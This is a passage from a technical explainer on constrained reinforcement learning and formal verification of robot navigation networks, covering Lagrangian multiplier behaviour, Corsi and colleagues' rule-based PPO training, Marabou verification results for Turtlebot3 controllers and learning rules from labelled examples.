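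$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\bigr)$$

λ<sub>k</sub> rises while the agent breaks rule *k* more often than the limit allows. It falls once violations drop below the limit, and the reward regains influence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

An invented example shows why the multiplier is hard to get right. In it, the limit is one violation per episode, η is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at zero.

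| Update | Violations per episode | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.31 |

The multiplier needs four updates to reach 0.33 but 33 more to return to zero, because an agent can exceed the limit by twelve violations but fall below it by only one. During those 33 updates, the agent trains under a penalty that no longer reflects its behaviour. It may settle into excessive caution, or start breaking the rule again once the penalty has fallen far enough. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this kind of overshoot and oscillation. Their method, taken from industrial control, adjusts the multiplier according to the current excess and how fast it is changing, as well as the accumulated total.

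### Three changes to the algorithm

Corsi and colleagues started from Lagrangian PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and the Lagrangian version adds the multipliers. They warn that it tends to optimise only the costs, which produces an agent that breaks few rules but does its job badly. They made three changes.

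One is a reward multiplier, α (unrelated to the α in Aurora's penalty formula). The policy now maximises

$$\alpha\,J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,J_{C_k}(\pi), \qquad \alpha \ge \sum_k \lambda_k$$

so that the reward always has at least as much weight as all the rules together.

To keep to that condition, they normalise the multipliers. If the update rule produces raw values λ̃<sub>k</sub>, the algorithm uses

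$$\lambda_k = \frac{\tilde\lambda_k}{2\sum_j \tilde\lambda_j}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Suppose the raw multipliers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 1, so the formula divides each by 2, which gives 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The rules have a total weight of 0.5, and the other 0.5 goes to the reward.

The formula gives exactly the same weights for raw multipliers of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. As soon as any multiplier is positive, the rules get a total weight of one half, and only the ratios between the multipliers affect how that half is divided among them. The rules' total weight therefore jumps from zero to its maximum instead of growing gradually as the agent breaks them, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss.

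With a single rule, the multiplier is always 0.5, so the objective becomes half of *J<sub>R</sub>* − *J<sub>C</sub>*, which is the original reward with a fixed penalty of 1 per violation. Corsi and colleagues ran one of their main experiments with a single rule. If the software followed the printed formula, that experiment tested a fixed penalty that switches on and off. Their text also describes clipping the multipliers so that their sum stays at or below one half. If the software instead rescaled the multipliers only when their sum exceeded one half, the penalty could rise gradually up to that cap.

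In the standard method, the multiplier has no cap and keeps rising for as long as the agent breaks the rule, so in principle the penalty will eventually outweigh any gain from doing so. With the cap, the penalty for a violation can never exceed 1 in units of the original reward. If a forbidden turn lets the agent reach the target instead of colliding, the agent gains 2 and will take the turn. The robot's designers would probably want this, but for a rule that must hold whatever the consequences, the cap has the same weakness as a fixed penalty.

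The last change makes the agent learn to navigate first and to obey the rules afterwards. All multipliers start at zero and stay there until the agent has succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes. Their learning rate is a tenth of the policy's. Early violations harm nobody in a simulator, but a robot that learned on real hardware would spend the first part of its training with no rules in force.

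Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, have since addressed the same early phase with a limit that tightens smoothly. Instead of demanding *d* from the start, their method sets a moving target that begins at the agent's current cost. If the cost starts at *x*<sub>0</sub> and is steady, the target at time *t* is

$$r(t) = d + (x_0 - d)(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-c\,t}$$

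where *c* sets the speed. For an agent with 13 violations per episode and a limit of 1, the target is about 3.4 at *ct* = 3 and 1.5 at *ct* = 5. Combined with an estimate of the disturbances that training itself causes, this reduced violations by up to 74% in their benchmark tests. Corsi and colleagues' late start is a cruder version of the same idea, with the advantage that it depends on how well the agent does its job. A schedule based on time alone can tighten before the agent has learned anything.

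### Fewer violations and more arrivals

Corsi and colleagues trained each algorithm with more than 100 random seeds, a large number for this field. The baseline was PPO on the original reward, without rules.

| | Baseline | Trained with all three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | about 87% | about 95% |
| Back-and-forth violations per episode | about 13 | almost none |
| Violations of the 180° rule | about 3 | almost none |
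| Turns when the way was clear | about 17 | almost none |

Agents trained with only the back-and-forth rule also reached about 95% and almost stopped breaking that rule. These numbers come from learning curves, so, like Aurora's, they describe agents during training.

The researchers then ran trained networks on a physical Turtlebot3 and confirmed that it behaved much as the simulated robot had. They do not report the number of runs, the success rate or the number of rule violations for the physical robot. This suggests that the networks transfer from simulation to hardware, but the evidence that they follow the rules comes from simulation.

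### Why rules might raise success

The constrained robots succeeded more often, even though a constraint only removes policies an agent may use and so can't raise the highest achievable reward. This is possible because training rarely finds the best policy, and a constraint can steer it away from poor ones. Corsi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the expert knowledge in the rules.

Agents trained without the clear-path rule did just as well, even though that rule blocks both turns and so leaves the agent only one of its three actions. The gain must therefore come from the single back-and-forth rule or from something in the modified algorithm. One plausible explanation is that a network with no memory can get caught between two headings, turning left in one and right in the other. Each turn uses up a step, so if episodes have a time limit, some robots will run out of time. The back-and-forth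 rule discourages this loop. Counting how many of the baseline's failures were collisions and how many were robots that never arrived would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

The size of the gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. Earlier in the paper, Corsi and colleagues write that agents trained on the original reward, without any rules, reached a success rate of about 95%. This probably means that good baseline runs reached 95% and the average over all seeds was 87%. If so, the rules, or the changes to the algorithm, mostly prevented bad training runs. That would help a team that can train only one agent. A team that trains a hundred and keeps the best would gain little in success rate, though it would still want the rules for the robot's behaviour.

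### Fixed penalties and standard Lagrangian PPO

Corsi and colleagues also tested standard Lagrangian PPO, without their three changes. It too reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate, which suggests that adding rules alone does not improve navigation. They call their changes crucial but report no runs with only one or two of them, so it is unclear whether the cap, the late start or the slower multipliers made the difference.

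*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in the standard algorithm in larger tests, which compared safe learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Lagrangian PPO kept its average cost under the limit in 23 of the 24 cases, more than any other method, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. On one task, changing a general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised Lagrangian PPO's reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This is a reason for caution about Corsi and colleagues' comparison, since a baseline that performs poorly may only need different settings.

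The other alternative was the fixed penalty of Yerushalmi and colleagues. The comparison used a penalty of 1.0 to measure success rates with all three rules, but 0.05 to count back-and-forth violations. Corsi and colleagues conclude that their agents break fewer rules. But at 0.05, the baseline's 13 back-and-forth violations subtract only 0.65 per episode, less than the reward for arriving. At 1.0, its 33 violations under all three rules subtract 33, far more than that reward. So 0.05 is probably too weak and 1.0 too strong, as some penalties were for Aurora. Showing that fixed penalties fail would require measuring both success and violations at the same penalty, and trying several values in between.

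The constrained version also starts applying penalties later. Under the printed formula, its penalties add up to 1 across the three rules and apply only once the agent can navigate, whereas a fixed penalty applies from the first step. An agent with a fixed penalty that started late might have done as well, but nobody has reported that experiment for this robot.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader search over fixed penalties, for a video game character. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried every combination of seven penalties per rule, ranging from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale.

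| Rules | Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | all satisfied the rule, and many also navigated well |
| marker and lava | 49 | 2 satisfied both rules and navigated well |
| marker, lava and energy | 343 | none satisfied all three rules and navigated well |

Each combination had only one training run, and seven values make a coarse grid, so a good setting for three rules may lie between the values tested, though it would still be hard to find by hand. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark supports the same conclusion on other tasks. Agents trained with costs subtracted from the reward stayed within the limit in 12 of the 24 settings, about half as many as agents trained with Lagrangian PPO.

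The general argument for constraints over fixed penalties is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence from Corsi and colleagues' own comparison. It is mainly that constraints take less effort to tune. A designer who adds a fourth scenario to a set of fixed penalties may have to readjust the other three. With constraints, the designer sets a limit for the new rule and trains again.

### More than three rules

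Corsi and colleagues tested their method with one rule and with three, and list scalability among the open questions. Roy and colleagues used up to five rules and normalised the multipliers differently. Their agent learned to obey each rule and still reach the goal when the rules were imposed separately, but with all five at once it obeyed the rules and failed entirely at navigation. It had found a trivial behaviour that broke no rule, and any step towards the goal would have broken one.

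The normalisation helps explain this. Roy and colleagues give the rules and the reward shares of a total weight of 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where the *z<sub>k</sub>* rise while the agent breaks the rules, *a*<sub>0</sub> is a constant and the reward gets whatever remains. With *a*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and five rules whose *z<sub>k</sub>* are all 0, the reward has a sixth of the weight. If all five rise to 3, it has about 1%. The agent then has almost no reason to navigate until it satisfies the rules.

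They made success a constraint by requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of that rate, the constraint's multiplier rises like the others. In the most effective version, that multiplier also sets the weight of the main reward, so the agent gets credit for progress before it first reaches the goal. With this addition, the agent satisfied all five rules and completed the task. On a much larger map, it satisfied four rules after up to 50 million training steps.

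Corsi and colleagues' cap solves the same problem more bluntly, by never letting the reward have less than half the weight. With many rules, the cap creates the opposite problem by making each penalty small. Under the printed formula, ten rules with equal raw multipliers would each carry a penalty of 0.1 per violation. If the agent keeps breaking one rule, that rule's share can grow as the multipliers of the others fall, but if the agent breaks several rules at once, each is enforced only weakly. An experiment with three rules can't show whether this happens in practice.

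Rules in a larger set of scenarios may also conflict, and there may then be no policy that satisfies every limit, whatever the weights. Roy and colleagues simulated this by telling their agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replacing the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier had grown so large by the time the rule was replaced that learning collapsed and did not recover. With normalisation, designers still have to find conflicts themselves, for example with the automatic searches for deadlocks that scenario programs allow.

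### Whether the limits hold

The scenarios prohibit certain actions entirely, but training only limits the average number of violations per episode. If the limit is 0.1, an agent can meet it by breaking the rule once every ten episodes, or by obeying it for 99 episodes and breaking it ten times in the hundredth.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports lopsided results of this sort from tests of Lagrangian PPO on a simulated car, with six trained agents and 200 episodes for each. Costs exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes, and in more than half of those (13.2% of all episodes) they exceeded four times the limit.

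Even the average does not always stay within the limit. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight standard tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten seeds per setting. With the standard multiplier update, the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings, by 1% to 11%. With the update proposed by Stooke and colleagues, it exceeded the limit in 7, and the worst average was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues used only one configuration of that update, with the term for the rate of change switched off, so the second result may reflect the tuning more than the method. Individual agents also varied widely around these averages. Spoor and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design" and ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

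Tomilin and colleagues' result, 23 settings out of 24, is less far ahead than it looks, because most of the overruns with the standard update were small. A method that steers the average cost towards a limit will often end up slightly above or below it.

There is also a theoretical reason why a finished agent may break a limit that training appeared to satisfy. In an invented example, the robot can take a shortcut that earns 2 with two violations or a detour that earns 1 with none, and the limit is an average of one violation per episode. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut half the time and earns 1.5 on average. At a multiplier of exactly 0.5, the two routes are worth the same. Just below that, the agent always takes the shortcut, so the multiplier rises. Just above it, the agent always takes the detour, so the multiplier falls. Training can alternate between the two routes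 indefinitely. The resulting policies meet the limit on average, but each one either breaks the rule twice per episode or earns less than the limit allows.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual mathematical guarantees cover only this average. Benefiting from them would require storing every policy from training and picking one at random for each use, which hardly anyone does. Their algorithm has a guarantee for the final policy. It adds a reward for keeping choices random, so the agent's behaviour changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of flipping. But the proof covers policies stored as tables or built from fixed features, not networks with hidden layers like the robot's.

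Another limitation of using a single multiplier per rule is that it gives the same weight to a violation in open space as to one next to a wall. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a requirement that must hold in every state needs a separate multiplier for each state, which a second network can supply. That network tends to make the oscillation worse, and the paper's main contribution is a way to stabilise it.

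These results concern other versions of the method, so they only partly apply to Corsi and colleagues' robot. The cap should prevent the multipliers from growing out of control, which makes the standard algorithm overcautious, and the low violation counts over more than 100 seeds are better evidence than most of the benchmark studies have. But the average could be close to zero even if a few networks regularly break a rule, or if many break it in rare situations. Corsi and colleagues write in their introduction that their policies "strictly adhere" to the constraints, but they acknowledge in their section on limitations that the method doesn't guarantee safe policies. They had to examine the networks one at a time to find out which could still break a rule.

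## Checking the trained robot controllers by formal verification

Formal verification of a network mathematically searches every input in a stated range for one that makes the network break a requirement. Corsi and colleagues applied it to the robot's networks after training. The networks trained with rules had almost stopped breaking them in simulation, but they found that 22 out of 60 could still make the robot turn back and forth on the spot.

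### What a clean record in simulation leaves open

A simulator tests a network only in the situations it generates. If a robot completes 1,000 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate is below 0.3% of episodes with 95% confidence, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. A fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a day could still commit 30 violations a day. This limit also assumes that the robots will meet the same mix of situations as in the simulator. A building with unusually narrow corridors may often put them in positions that the simulator almost never produced.

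Testing every combination of input values isn't feasible either. Trying only ten values for each of the network's nine inputs would take a billion tests, and these could still miss violations at values in between.

A controller with a high success rate can still cause avoidable collisions. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues collected 780 networks for the same robot, trained without scenarios, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training. For 752 of them, a verifier found an observation that would make the robot drive into an obstacle when it could have turned away.

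### Counterexample, proof or no answer

A verification query consists of a trained network *N*, a precondition *P* that limits the inputs, and a postcondition *Q* on the outputs. *Q* describes the behaviour the designers don't want, so it is the negation of the requirement. The verifier searches for an input *x* that satisfies

$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

If the verifier finds an input that *P* allows and that violates the requirement, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable") along with that input as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, and the requirement holds for every input that *P* allows. It may also run out of time or memory and return no result.

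An invented network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, the distance to the nearest object in front, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and to the side, *x*<sub>2</sub>, both between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons replace negative values with zero, as the neurons in the robot's networks do:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The score for moving forward is 5*h*<sub>1</sub>, the score for turning is *h*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. The designers require that the robot never move forward when the distance to the object in front is 0.2 or less. The precondition is therefore *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.2, and the postcondition is that the forward score is at least as high as the turning score.

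Violations fill only about 0.1% of this range, so 100 random tests would have a 90% chance of missing them all. A verifier can instead use the fact that each hidden neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). Once it fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear, so the verifier can calculate the largest possible lead of the forward score.

| *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Forward score minus turning score | Can forward win? |
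|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 6*x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>2</sub> − 5.1 | yes, by 0.1 at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 |
| on | off | does not apply | impossible case: *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.2, so the sum cannot reach 1 |
| off | on | *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.1 | no, because *x*<sub>2</sub> > *x*<sub>1</sub> |
| off | off | −0.1 | no |

The answer is SAT, with the counterexample *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1. If the designers ask only about objects at 0.15 or closer, the largest lead in the first row drops to −0.2 and the answer becomes UNSAT. Whether the same network passes the check therefore depends on the range the designers ask about.

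The number of cases doubles with each neuron. The networks of Amir and colleagues had 32 hidden neurons, which makes over four billion cases, and those of Corsi and colleagues had 64, which makes about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing rough bounds first. In the invented network with *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.15, the forward score is at most 0.75 and the turning score at least 0.1. These bounds overlap, so they don't prove the requirement. But the verifier can split the range at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.85. Below that value, *h*<sub>1</sub> is off and the forward score is 0, which is less than the turning score's minimum of 0.1. Above it, the turning score is at least 0.8, which is more than the forward score's maximum of 0.75, so these two rough calculations prove the requirement.

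This method, branch and bound, often works well, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the problem is NP-hard and that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Both robot studies used the verifier Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a complete rewrite of an earlier verifier, Reluplex. Its core is a solver for linear constraints, which it combines with bounds and case splits like those above. Marabou is sound and complete, which means that its answers are correct and that it would always reach one given unlimited time and memory.

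### How a rule about several steps becomes a query

The robot's network maps one observation to one action, but the back-and-forth rule concerns at least two actions, so the query contains two copies of the network. The first copy receives the observation before a turn, and the second receives the observation after it. The postcondition is that the first copy outputs a right turn and the second outputs a left turn.

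The query also has to link the two observations, or the verifier could return a pair that no robot would see in succession, such as one in which a wall vanishes between steps. Amir and colleagues made this link simple by setting the lidar beams 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. If the seven readings from left to right are *l*<sub>1</sub> to *l*<sub>7</sub> and the robot turns right, the next readings are *l*<sub>2</sub> to *l*<sub>8</sub>, of which only *l*<sub>8</sub> is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and its direction relative to the robot changes by 30°.

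Two copies are enough to check the whole rule, even though the scenario keeps track of a turn until the robot moves forward. The robot can only move forward, turn left or turn right, so every action between forward moves is a turn. The first turn in the forbidden direction must therefore come directly after a turn in the other direction.

A violation can also trap the robot in an endless loop, which is more serious than a wasted turn. A trained network that always takes the highest-scoring action responds the same way each time it gets the same observation, so if it turns right and then left in a room where nothing moves, it repeats those two turns forever. Amir and colleagues used the two-step query to find networks that can get stuck like this. During training, the agent chooses partly at random, so it eventually breaks out of such a loop. That may be one reason the violation counts from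 training look harmless.

Rules that cover more decisions need more copies of the network. To check whether the robot can spin in one direction forever, Amir and colleagues used twelve copies, one for each 30° turn in a full circle, for a total of 384 hidden neurons. The rule against large turns would need nine copies if the query followed the printed scenario code, under which the ninth turn is the first violation. At 64 hidden neurons per copy, that is 576. The rule against turning when the path is clear concerns a single decision and should need only one copy.

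Some requirements don't fit this scheme. Amir and colleagues wanted to verify that the robot always reaches its target eventually, a liveness requirement, but they had no map from which to predict later observations. They settled for ruling out loops in which the robot stays in one place, so a robot that drives around a table forever would still pass.

### Choosing among 780 controllers

The 780 networks came from three learning algorithms: DDQN, which learns a value for each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly; and PPO, which the robot's rule-based training was built on. Each algorithm produced 260 networks, from 52 random seeds with five versions per seed, saved after different amounts of training. Because smaller networks are quicker to verify, the networks had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the smallest size that still performed well.

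Amir and colleagues ran six queries on every network, or 4,680 in total, with limits of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory per query. The table gives the number of networks, out of 260, for which Marabou found a counterexample.

| Unwanted behaviour | Steps | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives into an obstacle straight ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| drives into an obstacle at front left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
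| drives into an obstacle at front right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| turns right and left forever | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| turns left forever | 12 | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| turns right forever | 12 | 56 | 120 | 30 |

One-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes, and twelve-step queries hours. About 29% of the twelve-step queries produced no answer, so the numbers in the last two rows are minimums.

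Only two of the 780 networks, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues measured how close an obstacle could be with each network still moving forward. They found this distance by binary search, repeating a one-step query. One network would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres ahead, while the other needed 0.88 metres. They preferred the first because it takes shorter routes and can reach targets close to obstacles.

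Networks selected by proof still have the proved property when they are tested again, whereas the network with the best of 780 test scores usually does worse, because its score was partly luck.

However, the proof applies only to the network that the verifier checked. Further training can make the network violate the proven property, so designers have to verify the final version. Amir and colleagues found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which one version of a network could not spin forever in a given direction but a later version from the same seed could.

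The researchers also compared verification with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and changes it step by step to raise the score of the unwanted action. The attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision counterexamples that Marabou found. It started only once per query, from the middle of the allowed range, and would probably have found more with additional starting points. But even with many starting points, a gradient attack cannot prove that no counterexample exists.

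The proofs in this study do not rule out every violation, because the check counted one only if the unwanted action outscored the alternatives by a set margin. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, and the margin was meant to make them comparable. Amir and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of the gap between the best and second-best scores in ordinary operation. For PPO, it was 4.821 in one-step queries and smaller in longer ones. A PPO network that scored driving into an obstacle 4 points above any other action would pass the one-step check, but the robot would still hit the obstacle. The number of flawed networks is therefore, if anything, an underestimate, and the two that passed have a guarantee only against violations that meet the margin.

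### The 120 networks trained with and without rules

Corsi and colleagues checked 60 networks trained with ordinary PPO and 60 trained with all three scenarios. Each network had passed a success threshold of 85%, so none could qualify by standing still. Marabou had up to 36 hours and 6 GB of memory for each of the 360 queries.

| Training | Rule | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
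| without rules | back-and-forth | 0 | 60 (100%) | 0 |
| without rules | turns over 180° | 0 | 51 (85%) | 9 (15%) |
| without rules | turning when clear | 0 | 60 (100%) | 0 |
| with rules | back-and-forth | 38 (63%) | 22 (37%) | 0 |
| with rules | turns over 180° | 41 (68%) | 0 | 19 (32%) |
| with rules | turning when clear | 34 (57%) | 9 (15%) | 17 (28%) |

No network trained without rules was proved to satisfy any of them, while more than half of the rule-trained networks were proved to satisfy each rule. This is the best evidence that the training method works, stronger than the learning curves, because a proof doesn't depend on the arenas in the simulator. Back-and-forth violations had almost disappeared from the learning curves, but verification showed that more than a third of the rule-trained networks could still commit one and, in a room where nothing else moves, repeat it forever.

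The observations that trigger the fault in the 22 flawed networks may rarely occur. The verifier stops at the first counterexample, so the results don't show how much of the input range those observations fill. The verifier returns SAT both for a network that fails on very few inputs and for one that turns back and forth in half of all rooms.

A timeout means only that 36 hours were not enough, so the queries established that between 68% and 100% of the networks satisfy the rule on large turns, and between 57% and 85% satisfy the rule on turning when clear. Leaving out the timeouts would raise the first result to 41 out of 41 and the second from 57% to 79%. There is some reason to think the networks in the unanswered cases satisfy the rules, since proving that no bad input exists tends to take longer than finding one. But a small pocket of bad inputs can take just as long to find. Nine of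 the networks trained without rules also timed out on large turns, and the other 51 all broke the rule, so it would be strange to assume that those nine satisfy it.

The yearly verification competition treats timeouts the same way. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

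The 17 timeouts on turning when clear are puzzling. One-step queries took seconds in the study by Amir and colleagues. The networks here were larger, but every two-step query on them finished. Either the rule was encoded in a more complicated way than its wording suggests, or these particular proofs were unusually hard.

The percentages also apply to each rule separately, but a robot needs a network that satisfies all three. Of the 60 networks, 22, 19 and 26 lacked a proof for the three rules respectively. These counts add up to more than 60, so every network could lack at least one proof, and the number with all three could be anything from 0 to 34.

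Corsi and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they claim that their policies "strictly adhere" to the rules and that verification "proved that our approach generates safe agents to deploy in any environment". The results support their caveats that the method does not guarantee safety and that verification may not always be feasible. The training method makes it likely that a network can be proved to obey a given rule, but each proof applies only to the network verified. A team could train several networks, verify each one and use one that passes, or add override rules to a network that fails.

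### What a proof covers

A proof applies only to the property the designers encoded and the inputs they allowed. In the query about obstacles straight ahead, Amir and colleagues set the front lidar reading between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres and all other readings to at least 20 centimetres, so that the robot would have room to turn. But when the robot squarely faces a flat wall, the two beams next to the front one also hit the wall, at about 1.15 times the distance. If the wall is closer than about 17.3 centimetres, these readings fall below 20 and the query no longer applies. A robot 20 centimetres from the wall could move forward 5 centimetres in one step, leaving it 15 centimetres away, and none of the three collision queries covers what it does next.

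The rule itself may also be wrong. The printed scenario meant to prevent turns over 180° allows a turn of 240°, so a network proven to obey it could still make that turn. Designers also write the query separately from the scenario, so the two may express different rules.

Two-step queries also assume that nothing around the robot moves between steps and that each turn is exactly 30°. A person walking past, a slipping wheel or a faulty lidar beam can produce a pair of observations that the proof doesn't cover. If a fault produces a wrong reading within the allowed range, a one-step proof still guarantees the right response to that reading, but that response may not suit the actual obstacle.

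Many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs with rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample very close to the boundary between two outputs may be valid on one computer and not on another. The 2026 competition therefore evaluated every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. For a robot that compares three scores, rounding matters only when two scores are almost equal.

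### Whether a counterexample can happen

A verifier treats all inputs in the allowed range alike, so it may return an observation that would never occur. This is less of a problem for the robot's one-step queries. The lidar beams are 30° apart and can each hit a different object, so a room with suitably placed posts could produce almost any set of seven readings. The robot also has no map and should cope with any room, so Amir and colleagues allowed nearly every combination of readings.

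Most rooms have flat walls, which make neighbouring sensor readings similar, so a counterexample may require a cluttered arrangement that no building contains. When Amir and colleagues used networks that had failed verification to control a physical Turtlebot, the robot collided and got stuck. Such failures can therefore happen on a real robot, but the tests don't show how often they would happen in an ordinary building.

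A wide range makes a proof very strong, because the proof also covers situations that never occur, but some counterexamples will be false alarms. A narrow range gives fewer false alarms but may leave out something real, like the flat wall at 15 centimetres. For a safety rule, the wide range seems better as long as the verifier can finish, since designers can examine any false alarms but wouldn't see a situation they forgot to include.

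### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The number of verification tools has grown since these experiments. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition ranked 13 on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to compute bounds, won both times. Marabou was not ranked in either year.

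In both years, the problems used networks ranging from one with about 100 weights to an image classifier with 138 million. A tool may fail on any of these problems. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some tasks for the largest network change only a single pixel of a given image, while the queries for the robot's networks, which have about 500 to 1,500 weights, cover almost everything the robot could observe.

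Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This raises the question of how to check the verifier itself. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a proof. If tools disagree and none has produced a valid counterexample, the proof counts as correct. Designers who rely on a proof for a real robot would be safer getting it from two unrelated tools.

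A 2026 change to the competition's standard query format helps with rules about several steps. The old format could not express a property that uses the same network more than once, as the back-and-forth query does. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such properties, and that the tools already handled most of the problems written in it.

For reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues conclude that checking single decisions is the most mature form of verification, and that checks over many steps are still limited by the computation they require. All but one of the formal methods in their overview examine one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues include Marabou in this group, although Amir and colleagues extended it to twelve steps by copying the network. When a proof is infeasible, newer methods estimate a bound on the probability of an unsafe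 action within the allowed range. Such a bound is weaker than a proof but can be estimated for larger networks.

Tools can verify longer sequences when the equations of motion are known. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate event with four tools and 12 control problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a car at a safe distance for 5 seconds, making 50 decisions, one every 0.1 seconds. In another, a network with 500 hidden neurons steers a small vehicle for 10 seconds, also with 50 decisions. Several of the controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller instead of from a reward, but the verification problem is the same. These 50 steps are not directly comparable with the robot's twelve, because the tools use the vehicle's equations of motion and start from a very small range of positions, such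 as 9.5 to 9.55 for one coordinate, while the robot's queries start from almost any observation.

Agents with a learned memory are even harder to verify. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that current methods cannot verify them effectively. One approach turns the memory into a finite set of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the memory's size. Another requires full knowledge of the environment and becomes unmanageable over long sequences.

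A scenario's own memory is much easier to handle because it is small and its designers know exactly how it works. If Aurora, the congestion controller, received the scenario's counter as an input, the rule against three rate increases in a row would concern a single decision, because it would only require the network not to raise the rate when the counter is two. Similarly, if the robot's network received the direction of its last turn, checking the back-and-forth rule would require one copy of the network instead of two.

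## Rules learned from labelled examples of bad behaviour

Someone had to write down every rule for the congestion controller and the wheeled robot before training could enforce it. Designers often can't do this. A person watching a robot dog may see at once that it walks badly but be unable to express the fault as a formula. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) link this difficulty to Polanyi's paradox, the idea that we know more than we can tell.

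In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) object that most safe reinforcement learning assumes designers know what the undesirable behaviour is and can specify it. In their method, a person only labels examples, and a program learns decision trees from the labels. These trees serve as the rules instead of hand-written scenarios, though Carmel and Katz suggest that scenarios could later replace them.

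### From labels to a tree

The method starts with an agent that has already been through training.

1. An expert looks at recordings of the agent and labels state-action pairs as desirable or undesirable.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the labels. The tree asks a series of questions about the state and the action, such as "is this value below 1.2?", and each path through the questions ends in one of the two labels. It can therefore classify pairs that nobody has labelled.
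3. The designers read the tree to find out what the undesirable pairs have in common, and correct it if necessary.
4. The agent trains again, and earns less whenever the tree classifies its action as undesirable.
5. The designers repeat the training with larger and smaller reductions and keep the agent with the best reward.

The last step, choosing an agent by reward alone, is odd for a method that aims to reduce bad behaviour. If a strong penalty lowers the reward, this step favours an agent with a weak penalty or none.

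Unlike a scenario, a tree also has no memory, so it could not express the rule against three rate increases in a row unless the state recorded the agent's recent actions.

### A penalty that scales with the reward

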